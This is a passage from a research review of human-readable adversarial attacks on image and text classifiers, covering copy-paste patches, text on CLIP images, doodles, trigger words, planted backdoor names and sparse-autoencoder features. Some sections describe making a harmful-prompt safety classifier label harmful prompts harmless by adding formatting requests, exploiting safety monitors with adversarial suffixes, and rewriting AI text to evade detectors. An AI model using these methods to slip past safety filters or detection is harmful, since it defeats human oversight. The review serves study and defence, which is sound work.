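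In this layer, a single weight connects each neuron to each scene class, so it is easy to get from a neuron's description to an attack. Mu and Andreas listed the neurons with the largest weights for a class and looked for descriptions that should have little to do with that class. The class "swimming hole" depended heavily on a neuron for water that isn't blue. When they recoloured the water in a photograph of a swimming hole to make it blue, the classifier's prediction changed to "grotto". A neuron that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room". Neither edit changed the true label, since a swimming hole can have blue water and a corridor with an igloo in it is still a corridor.

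Mu and Andreas also tried the altered photographs on three other kinds of network trained on the same scenes. The blue water produced "grotto" in many of the networks, which suggests that those networks had learned the same bias from the training photographs. The igloo attack did not work across networks, so they consider it a quirk of the one they had examined. This difference makes sense if the igloo attack relies on a neuron that happens to combine two unrelated things, because another network would not necessarily combine the same two.

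These are all selected examples, with no success rate over many photographs. Mu and Andreas did vary the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the classifier kept its original prediction. Above that size, the igloo changed the prediction quite reliably, while an object that turned "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable.

### Writing on the picture

For some classifiers, the pasted patch can be a word. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to match each picture with its caption. Developers can use it as a classifier by giving it the names of the classes, or by training a linear classifier on its image features.

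Many neurons in the image network respond to a concept in any form. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man, and to a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not explain the remaining 6%.

If a neuron responds to both an object and a word, an attacker can try to make the model misclassify an image as that object by adding the word to it. In OpenAI's example, a finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and putting the string on a picture of a dog can make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues also stuck incorrect handwritten labels on everyday objects such as an apple, which often changed the classification. They present these labels as a proof of concept and give no success rate for them.

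To measure how often the attack succeeds, they digitally overlaid text on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at the same eight positions on each. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's top answer to the intended class. The table gives results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features.

| Text | Intended class | Source of the idea | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
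| trash | waste container | a neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | a search through class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | a neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | a neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Their best attacks reached 97%. The classifier labeled only 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attack, so at least 21 of the 95.4 percentage points for "trash" come from photographs it had already mislabeled.

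Studying CLIP's neurons showed that writing could control the classifier and suggested words to use that are not class names, such as "trash" and "meow". But anyone who knows that CLIP responds to writing can write the name of the class they want. Goh and colleagues point out that a six-year-old could do this without any access to the model. The attack only works on models with neurons that respond to text. These models are also vulnerable to the older, gradient-based attacks. *Pixels still beat text* reports that using gradients to alter small photographs made it very easy to switch CLIP from one class to another.

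Newer systems are still vulnerable to misleading text. *SCAM* (2025) found that it significantly reduced the accuracy of both CLIP-like models and large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The vision-language models inherit the problem from their image networks, although a bigger language model can reduce it. Digitally added text had much the same effect as real text in the scene, which supports using overlaid text to estimate how well handwriting would work.

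### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

These attacks start from single neurons, many of which respond to a mixture of things. A sparse autoencoder provides a larger set of features, most of them spread over many neurons. An attacker using these features in the same way would look for one whose description is unrelated to a class but whose direction raises that class's logit, and then paste something that activates it into the image.

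Recent work has developed much of what is needed to build attacks from interpreted features, though for other purposes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on the patch activations of image networks, including CLIP. It treats each feature as a hypothesis about the network to test with a controlled experiment. A copy-paste attack is one such experiment, since a patch based on a wrong description should have no effect.

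Other researchers use the features for defence. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) changes the activity of selected features to defend CLIP against misleading text in images, such as "tiger" written across a photograph of something else. Its results against such text were the best at the time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses autoencoders to detect attacks on vision-language models.

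### Starting from the attack

An attacker can also work in the opposite direction, by letting a gradient search find an attack and then working out which feature it exploits. This requires an attack that people can describe. Changes to individual pixels usually look like noise, so *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* searches inside BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. Changing BigGAN's internal activations tends to produce recognisable shapes and textures. The search solves

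minimise over δ: the average of *L*(target label, *f*(photograph with patch)) + a penalty on the patch

where δ is the change to the generator's activations, *f* is the classifier and *L* is its loss. The average covers many photographs, positions and distortions, so the patch has to work on pictures the search has never used. The penalty discourages fine-grained noise. Optional extra terms favour a patch that looks realistic and resembles some definite class other than the target.

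The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and each patch covered one-sixteenth of the picture. The researchers compared seven versions of the method. For each, they collected 250 patches that the classifier did not assign to the target class when given them alone, and tested each patch on 100 photographs. The version that optimised pixels directly, with no generator and no disguise, was the least effective. When a shrunken photograph of the target class was pasted in instead, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so the patches' effect must have come from more than showing a small picture of the target.

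The patches also worked when printed. The researchers made 100 more, printed the ten strongest, and photographed each beside nine objects. Over the 90 photographs, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. This average covers only patches chosen for their strength.

A person then has to work out why a patch succeeds. The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles. Either the circles or a hidden pattern that only the network responds to might have caused the error. To find out, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. The photograph did not come from the search, so a hidden pattern left by the search could not explain the change. Their patches also suggested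 that a blue object could make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, and photographs of blue objects confirmed this in the same way.

These tests show that a person can interpret a patch correctly, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks, and their pictures show the six of 50 photographs in which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most.

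Working backwards has an advantage over starting from neurons because the attacker chooses both the original class and the target, whereas a list of neuron descriptions shows what contributes to "African elephant" in general. The researchers generated pictures that strongly activate each of the two elephant classes, and found no more blue in the African ones than in the Indian ones. The blue appeared only when the search started from photographs of Indian elephants.

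### Automating the search for natural patches

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), by two of the same researchers and a third, runs the search without a person. The program passes ten patches from the generator and 265,457 natural images through the classifier and records the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It selects the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a generated patch, excluding any for which the classifier ranks the target among its top ten classes. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target.

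The program found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet copy-paste attacks that Casper and colleagues knew of, including three from the activation atlas. Most of the patches resembled those that people had chosen. The program also found new attacks that are easy to describe. Patches of cats made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and patches of young children made it label bicycles built for two as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training data. Other attacks, such as a patch of parallel lines that produced the label "spatula", seem to come from the way the network represents images.

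Because the search is automatic, the researchers could run it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They paired each class with the five others the network most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs labelled as the target with the patch minus the share without it.

| Patches | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| All natural patches, similar classes | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
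| Best natural patch for each pair, similar classes | 963 of 5,000 (19%) |
| Control: pieces of photographs of the target class, similar classes | 10.4% |
| Natural patches, clothing to traffic objects | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

The control is a useful benchmark because pasting a piece of a real carton into an image should push the classifier towards "carton", and that isn't a flaw. Natural patches, which were supposed to show something other than the target, succeeded about two-thirds as often as the control patches. Some may have resembled the target more than intended, because the classifier screened them rather than a person.

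The last row covers attempts to make the network classify clothing as traffic objects, such as a cardigan as a fire engine. The generated patches usually succeeded on more than half the photographs, but only one natural patch did. This suggests that copy-paste attacks mostly switch the network's answer between classes it already treats as similar. For 87 of the 100 clothing and traffic pairs, at least one natural patch worked on at least one photograph, but that is easy to achieve with ten patches and many photographs to try.

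The program finds a working patch first and a person describes it afterwards, which reverses the order of a feature-derived attack. The description is an interpretation of a successful attack, so someone would have to test it on new pictures, as with the traffic light.

### Looking for flaws that someone planted

It is hard to say how many flaws these methods miss, because nobody has a complete list of a network's flaws. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, dealt with this by planting 12 flaws of their own. They trained a ResNet-50 further on ImageNet data in which they had altered a few pictures or labels, so that it learned to associate a chosen trigger with a wrong class. (This kind of trigger is part of a picture, not a string of words.)

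Four of the triggers were small pasted images. A smiley emoji, for example, made the classifier label 95.8% of pictures "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which led to the label "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

They then used nine tools, including the BigGAN method, a new variant of it, and the automated search for natural patches, to generate pictures of what might cause each error. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each error, participants picked the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

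The two BigGAN methods and the automated search were among the best tools, but no single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. People scored highest when they saw the results of all nine tools together, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools succeeded in revealing the changes of style.

For each flaw, Casper and colleagues picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the output for the wrong class when their activations were doubled. Pictures of what activates these neurons helped people less than pictures of what activates the wrong class's output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten had little to do with it. This is evidence against building attacks from single neurons, but not against using features in general,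 since a feature can be a direction across many neurons.

Real flaws may be harder to find than these planted flaws, because planting tends to create an unusually strong association. Participants also chose from eight options that included the right answer, whereas someone examining a real classifier would have to think of it.

### Strokes that a person can copy

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, made gradient-based attacks simple enough for a person to draw. Their search adds one or three thin black curves to a photograph and moves the points that define each curve to lower the classifier's confidence in the true label. It also shifts and distorts the curves at random, because a person will never copy them exactly. Once the curves fool the classifier, the search starts to shrink them.

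They tested the attack on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 vision transformer, both of which classified photographs into 101 classes. For each setting, they used 400 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Twenty people then copied the successful doodles by hand on a computer or tablet.

| Classifier | Curves | Computer's drawing succeeded | Person's copy also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
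| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 (16%) | 52 (13%) |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 (62%) | 208 (52%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 (13%) | 35 (9%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 (43%) | 131 (33%) |

Between 66% and 84% of the successful doodles still worked after a person copied them. These rates cover many photographs, but they measure how well people can reproduce an attack that a gradient search designed for each one. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some doodles destroy the picture's meaning, in which case the true label may no longer apply.

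A few doodles suggested rules that people could apply to new photographs without another search. Three small circles on a helicopter made the ResNet-50 label the image "airplane", one curve on a leopard's body changed the label to "mayfly", and one line on a wrench changed it to "umbrella". Nara and Matsui drew new doodles using these rules and caused more misclassifications, but they show only selected successes and do not report how often the rules fail.

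A rule of this kind describes the drawing but not what the network responds to. One doodle made the classifier label a crab as an ant. A heat map of the areas that mattered most to the classifier's answer showed that the strokes covered the part of the crab it had relied on before, and that the answer now depended on a single leg, which looks like an ant's. The strokes worked by hiding that part of the crab, so a person who tried to draw a more ant-like doodle would have misunderstood the attack.

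The doodles' success also depended heavily on the classifier. Of the hand-drawn copies that fooled one of the two classifiers, between 17% and 27% also fooled the other.

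## How are readable attacks on text classifiers built from interpreted features?

An attacker can put a word into a sentence much as Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a corridor. The result has to read as a sentence, though, and the new word may change its meaning. Building such an attack takes five steps:

1. Describe what activates a feature.
2. Find out which class the feature pushes the classifier towards.
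3. Write a natural sentence that activates the feature where that class would be wrong.
4. Decide the true label of the new text.
5. Compare the classifier's answer with its answer to a matched text, which has the same true label but doesn't activate the feature.

Without the last step, a changed answer shows only that the edit mattered. One edit usually changes several things about a sentence, so the feature may not be responsible.

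### From a neuron to a sentence

Mu and Andreas took the first four steps with a sentence-inference model trained on SNLI. They ran their formula search on the model's last hidden layer, using 10,000 sentence pairs. The formulas could refer to the 2,000 most common words, to parts of speech, and to how many words the two sentences share.

For the neuron called unit 39, the search returned a formula that is true when the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the premise contains no adverb, no "hair" and no "'s". The three exclusions look like accidents of the sample, but an attacker can add "nobody" to a hypothesis.

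As in the scene classifier, each neuron in this layer has one weight per class, and the product of its activation and that weight is added to the class's logit. The table uses unit 39's real weights and an invented activation of 20. Activations range from 19 to 32 in the examples Mu and Andreas print for other neurons.

| Class | Weight | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.117 | −2.34 |
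| Neutral | −0.053 | −1.06 |
| Contradiction | 0.047 | +0.94 |

The contradiction logit gains 3.28 relative to the entailment logit, which multiplies the ratio of contradiction's probability to entailment's by about 27. It gains 2.00 relative to the neutral logit, which multiplies the ratio of contradiction's probability to neutral's by about 7. Other neurons also respond to the new word, so the real change could be larger or smaller.

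The third step is to write the sentence. Adding a trigger in front of the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" would give "Nobody the ladies are cooking", which is not a sentence. Mu and Andreas instead wrote "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which is clear enough for a person to label correctly. Given the premise about three women preparing a meal, the correct label is neutral, but the model predicted "contradiction".

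The original hypothesis is a poor match for the fifth step, since it lacks both the word "nobody" and the claim that no one else is cooking. "Only the ladies are cooking" would be better, because it makes the same claim without the word. If the model classified that sentence as neutral, the word would be the cause of the error. If it predicted "contradiction" again, the model might be misinterpreting the claim itself. Mu and Andreas do not report such a comparison, and they warn against treating a neuron's description as causal proof.

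### When the true label moves

They give four examples for the inference model, and the edit changes the true label to neutral in every one.

| What the neuron responds to | Edit | True label before the edit | Model's answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in the hypothesis | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Entailment | Entailment, then contradiction |
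| "Couch" and similar words in the hypothesis | "5 women sit around a table" gains "near a couch" | Entailment | Entailment, then contradiction |
| "Sitting", "eating" or "sleeping" in the hypothesis | The premise no longer mentions that a woman with golf balls is reaching into a hole | Contradiction | Contradiction both times |
| "Inside" or "indoors" in the hypothesis | In the premise, two people sit in a pool instead of a station | Entailment | Entailment both times |

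In the last two rows, the hypothesis already contained the word that activates the neuron. The edit to the premise removed the reason for the original label, but the model's answer did not change. For example, in the third hypothesis the woman is sitting down, which contradicts a premise in which she is reaching into a golf hole, but not one in which she is only holding golf balls.

An attack is harder to score when the correct label changes, but a writer can often avoid this. In an invented, untested example, the premise "The street is empty" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street", which contains the cue word "nobody". Few readers would dispute the entailment label. "The street is deserted" would serve as the matched sentence without the cue word.

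Mu and Andreas chose their four examples as illustrations and give no success rate. The evidence that "nobody" works widely comes from Wallace and colleagues, who had already found the word by gradient search. When they put it in front of every neutral hypothesis in a test set, one model's accuracy on those pairs fell from 84.62% to 0.53%. They added "nobody" alone, without the "but" that makes the result a sentence.

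### Well-described neurons and wrong answers

The inference model tended to be less accurate when its better-explained neurons were active. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the model's accuracy on the pairs that activated it and compared this with how well the neuron's formula fitted. The correlation was −0.60. The scene classifier showed the opposite tendency, with a correlation of +0.31.

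They attribute the difference to the concepts available for the formulas. Recognising a bathroom partly consists of recognising sinks and toilets, so a neuron that detects sinks helps recognise bathrooms. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on what both mean, and a rule about single words is too simple to determine that. If such a rule describes a neuron well, the neuron is probably responding to a dataset cue.

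This makes the best-described neurons a good place for an attacker to start, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron will be useful. Mu and Andreas call the behaviour of unit 473 unclear, although its score of 0.586 is well above unit 39's 0.465. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the hypothesis, which is true of most pairs. The neuron lowers the logit for contradiction, so it may be active when the usual signs of contradiction are missing. That interpretation is speculative, and it doesn't give an attacker a word to insert.

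### Matched sentences in bulk

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) made the matched comparison systematically. It searched for dataset cues in MNLI, another large collection of sentence pairs, and tested them on classifiers built from the language models BERT and RoBERTa. These cues are patterns in the text, so the method covers the later steps of an attack without examining features inside the model.

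Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read unlabelled examples, propose patterns, and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false. They kept ten patterns that reliably occurred with a particular label. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. A pattern's effect is the average change in the probability the classifier gives to the label associated with that pattern.

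The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (percentage points) | Classifiers that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
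| The hypothesis contains a negation, such as "not" or "never" | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. "Nobody" isn't on the list of negations, so the model behind unit 39 had learned one case of a broader pattern that also appears in newer classifiers.

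Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The point is sensible, but this row supports it only weakly. Removing the cue lowered the probability about as much as removing the cues above it did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the effect may have failed the test because there were too few examples. The RoBERTa results are better evidence, because three cues that affected BERT had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

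In an audit of 100 rewrites, the original label still held for 94. If the other six all moved the classifier's probability from near 100% to near zero, they alone would produce an average change of six points. That is unlikely, but the possibility makes the effects of seven or eight points less certain than the 15 points for word overlap. When a pair contained more than one cue, the rewrite also removed several together, so each figure is an upper limit on its cue's effect.

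A person can also exploit word overlap, which a fixed trigger cannot do. Mu and Andreas describe a neuron, unit 99, that responds mainly to pairs with at least 75% overlap and pushes towards entailment. Someone who knew this could pair the premise "The dog chased the man" with "The man chased the dog", which uses the same words but does not follow. The HANS test set consists of pairs with high overlap, half of which are not entailed. BERT's accuracy on it was about 52% and RoBERTa's was 74%, while guessing would score 50%.

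The same procedure found no exploitable cues in movie reviews. The candidates were words such as "superb" and "stupid", and removing them while keeping the review's opinion changed the classifier's probabilities by less than one point on average. The classifier evidently recognised the opinion from the rest of the text. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The test covered one classifier and one training run.

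### An actor's name as a cue

A useful cue for movie reviews must therefore express no opinion. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained a classifier based on GPT-2 on nearly 25,000 reviews, of which 0.3% had been altered. They tested the classifier on about 10,000 new reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name.

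| Review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09% correct | 96.78% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 69.91% correct | 33.43% | 87.41% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Changing an actor's name doesn't change a review's sentiment, so the true label stays the same and the version with the original name is an almost ideal comparison. The figures cover the whole test set, and anyone could make the edit, which few readers would notice. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier mislabeled every review with the misleading name.

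Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affects the answer. They swapped the planted name for a random one in one model component at a time and measured how the logits changed. They found that a few attention heads in the late layers pick up the name and write a label directly into the position where the model gives its answer. Switching those heads off cut the average drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point.

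This is stronger causal evidence than exists for unit 39, and it shows that a readable weakness can depend on a few identifiable parts of a model. But the researchers knew the cue before they looked inside the model, and someone attacking an unfamiliar classifier would still have to find the name.

### Searching a classifier for features

Sparse autoencoders can help with that search because they supply thousands of candidate features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for browsing these features. The paper's example classifier sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

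For every feature, the tool shows the passages that activate it most and the classes the model predicts for articles containing it. Users can also rank features by how often they accompany a particular error, for instance by the share of articles containing each feature that are Sci/Tech but that the model labels "Business". This ranking is a shortcut to the second step, but a feature that often accompanies an error may not cause it.

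Users can type in a sentence and see whether it activates the feature. Five PhD students who tried the tool sometimes struggled to reproduce a feature's behaviour this way, partly because the tool showed only a few words around each activating token. A feature can depend on earlier words outside that window, so even a snippet copied from the display may fail to activate it. Some features also had no clear interpretation. Kerrigan and colleagues built no attacks, but an attacker would face the same difficulties between the first step and the third.

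### A formatting cue

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) built an attack from a feature and tested it on hundreds of inputs. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did the work, presents it as preliminary. The team trained simple classifiers to label prompts "harmful" or "harmless" from a language model's activations. Some classifiers used the raw activations, and others used the features of a sparse autoencoder. Every weight in the feature-based classifiers belongs to a feature that a person can inspect.

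One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about formatting. Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, so the weight looked suspicious. The feature was active on 10% to 15% of prompts in three synthetic sets, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned a correlation in the dataset.

Bricken and colleagues then took three ordinary formatting requests that strongly activated the feature and added each to 300 prompts labelled harmful. The classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting inputs "harmless". The true label was still "harmful", because a formatting request doesn't change the substance of a prompt.

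The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake, although it had no separate weight for formatting. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, and the autoencoder only made the cue visible. To test whether the autoencoder was needed to find such cues, Bricken and colleagues also looked for them in the raw activations. They took the activations with the largest weights, found phrases that recurred in the prompts where those activations were highest, and added three of these phrases to prompts in the same way. The great majority of the prompts were still classified as "harmful".

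That comparison favours features, but it used only three phrases on each side. The formatting requests were also much longer than the phrases from the raw activations, and a longer addition may change a classifier's output more, whatever it contains. A neutral ending of the same length would have tested whether length explained the difference. Bricken and colleagues did not compare either set with a gradient-based attack, so the result doesn't show whether a readable cue works better or worse than an optimised string.

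They also set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier, which then did worse on most of the synthetic test sets and about the same on prompts written by people. This fits the idea of a dataset cue, since a classifier that uses the cue scores higher on test sets that contain it. A developer who judged the repair by those synthetic scores would have put the feature back. They do not report whether the formatting requests still worked on the retrained classifier.

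Bricken and colleagues consider features particularly well suited to finding such cues. In a later check, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) agreed that autoencoder features look promising for this purpose, but they got similar results with simple methods that do not use an autoencoder. They looked for cues but did not repeat the attack.

Features can also come from existing attacks. The 2026 workshop paper *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports that separate gradient-found strings had human-interpretable neurons in common, and that interpreting these neurons led to readable examples that transferred to a much larger classifier.

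### Thousands of descriptions put to the test

The largest test of using feature descriptions to guide edits concerns classifiers that decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built such detectors from the features of Google's Gemma 2 model. A language model described each feature in at most 20 words, then predicted from the description alone how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The stricter detectors used only features for which these predictions were accurate.

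Many of the most influential features are very narrow. One that responds to double colons after bold headings was active in over 54,000 AI-written peer reviews but only 11 human ones.

In the first experiment, a language model received a document and a description of one feature, and rewrote the document to remove only that feature. Dugan and colleagues compared how much the rewrite changed the detector's output with how much the output changed when they set the same feature to zero inside the detector. If the description is right and the rewrite removes nothing else, the two changes should match. This is the matched comparison again, applied to removing a feature.

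They ran it on 1,000 documents from each of two collections, with about 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites for each version of the detector. On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.69 to 0.81, and the changes had the same sign for 89% to 99% of the features. On texts of many kinds, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.62. Many common features in this second collection respond to punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can rarely avoid. For one detector of AI peer reviews, the correlation was higher for features with better descriptions, rising from 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for the quarter with the highest.

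In the second experiment, a language model rewrote AI-written texts to pass as human-written, with or without descriptions of the features that had led detectors to flag them. The rewriting cannot change the true label, because the text is still AI-written. One round of rewriting with the descriptions usually flipped between two and ten times as many predictions as rewriting without them. It also changed fewer words, 6% to 29% compared with 24% to 39%. After up to three rounds, rewriting with the descriptions flipped at least 60% of the predictions for most detectors.

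One detector of AI peer reviews was an exception, with 3.4% flipped after one round and 21.8% after three. It used evidence from about 150 features that were active on most texts, and the rewriting model was given only the ten strongest on each side. An attack written from descriptions needs a classifier that relies heavily on a few features, as was the case with Unit 39 and the formatting feature.

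The set-up also contributed to the high success rates. These detectors use only features with good descriptions, so the descriptions left out little that the detectors relied on. An ordinary classifier may also rely on features that nobody has managed to describe. Unlike the generic rewrites, the guided ones were made using the detector's scores, so the experiment can't separate the value of a description's wording from the value of knowing which features matter to the detector.

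### Using the inside of a model without describing it

*Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) attacks Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as it judges the quality of short arguments. A small layer added partway through the network converts the activations at each position into a guess at a word. Dhole replaces the original word in the argument with one of these guesses, or lets the model write a new ending from that point. Choosing the replacement requires no gradients, but Dhole does not identify or describe a feature, or predict which way the swap will shift the model's judgment.

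The effect was small. With a few rated examples in its prompt, the judge's accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34, and the accuracy of a version trained for the task fell from 0.60 to 0.57. There were only 75 test examples, so the drops amount to about six answers and two answers, respectively. Some swaps damaged the grammar, and others raised the accuracy. Dhole suggests that the swaps that raised accuracy may have made the argument clearer, in which case its true quality may also have changed.

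## What does it cost to make a gradient search write readable text?

A gradient search usually writes gibberish because its loss doesn't reward proper sentences. To fix this, researchers mainly either restrict the search to texts that a text generator can produce or add a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Both methods rule out some strings that would have fooled the classifier, so the attack may succeed less often. The meaning of readable words can also change the text's true label.

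### Searching inside a text generator

Some text generators turn a list of random numbers into a sentence. Researchers call the space of these lists the generator's latent space. Similar lists tend to give similar sentences, so a search can move through this space in small steps and still get something close to English at each step.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched a latent space without using gradients. They trained a second network to convert a sentence into a list of numbers in that space, then tried random lists nearby, widening the range until the classifier's answer changed. In one example, the premise describes a man grilling, and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. The search changed the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog", and one classifier changed its answer to "entailment".

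The search had to move further to fool more accurate classifiers. The average distance was 0.12 for an inference classifier with 62% accuracy, 0.14 for one with 70% and 0.26 for one with 89%. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, readers rated the sentences that fooled the 70% classifier as similar to the originals 81% of the time, compared with 58% for the 89% classifier. Zhao and colleagues assume that small changes keep the true label but acknowledge that large ones may not.

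Song and colleagues added gradients to this idea and looked for a single trigger that works on many inputs. Their method is called NUTS, for Natural Universal Trigger Search. Its generator has two parts: a decoder that writes sentences from short numerical codes, and a network that turns random numbers into codes like those of real sentences. For positive reviews, the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, *n*₀.
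2. Run the generator to turn the list into a trigger.
3. Put the trigger in front of a set of positive reviews and compute the classifier's loss on "positive".
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the random numbers, and move them in the direction that raises it.
5. If the numbers are now too far from *n*₀, pull them back to the limit.
6. Return to step 2, for 1,000 steps in all.

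Steps 4 and 5 make up the update rule:

*n*ₖ₊₁ = Π[*n*ₖ + η · ∇*L*(*f*(*t*; *x*), *y*)]

Here *t* is the trigger that the generator writes from *n*ₖ, *x* is a review, *y* is its true label and η sets the step size. The rule resembles the PGD update for images, but it uses the gradient itself instead of only its sign, and the projection Π limits the total distance from *n*₀ instead of the change to each number. The decoder's choice of a word has no derivative, so the search uses a smooth approximation of that choice to pass the gradient back.

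The distance limit controls readability. A small limit leaves few triggers to choose from, but a large one lets the search reach lists unlike those the generator normally receives, and the generator then writes poor text. Song and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 50 and chose 10.

They ran the search from 256 random starts and ranked the resulting triggers by

score = *m*₁ + 0.05 · *m*₂

where *m*₁ is the classifier's remaining accuracy as a fraction and *m*₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token on the trigger. Lower is better for both. One unit of GPT-2 loss therefore counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

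Ranking this way weakened the attack only slightly. For eight-word triggers on positive reviews, it left the classifier's accuracy at 26.95%, compared with 26.84% when choosing by accuracy alone. It also reduced GPT-2's loss from 8.80 to 6.85, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 6,600 to about 940. On negative reviews, the ranking left accuracy 0.87 percentage points higher, with a similar gain in fluency.

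Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, accuracy and GPT-2 loss had a correlation of only −0.08. Song and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and success. But all these candidates came from the generator, so the correlation doesn't show how much using a generator reduces the attack's success. Measuring that reduction requires a comparison with an unconstrained search.

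### How much success NUTS gives up

Song and colleagues made this comparison with the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, which picks each word by its effect on the loss. Both methods used the same vocabulary and, for reviews, the same ban on sentiment words. As a control, Song and colleagues had the generator write 256 random texts and kept the most damaging one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with eight-word triggers.

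| Inputs under attack | No trigger | NUTS | Unconstrained search | Best of 256 random generator texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% | 43.23% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% | 39.69% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% | 8.01% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% | 42.79% |

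Requiring readable text makes the attack 11 percentage points less effective on positive reviews and 6 points less effective on negative ones. The loss is larger for shorter triggers. With three-word triggers, the classifier was still 43.01% accurate on positive reviews under NUTS, compared with 18.92% under the unconstrained search. A generator has few ways to write a plausible three-word phrase, and one of its best was "but neither the".

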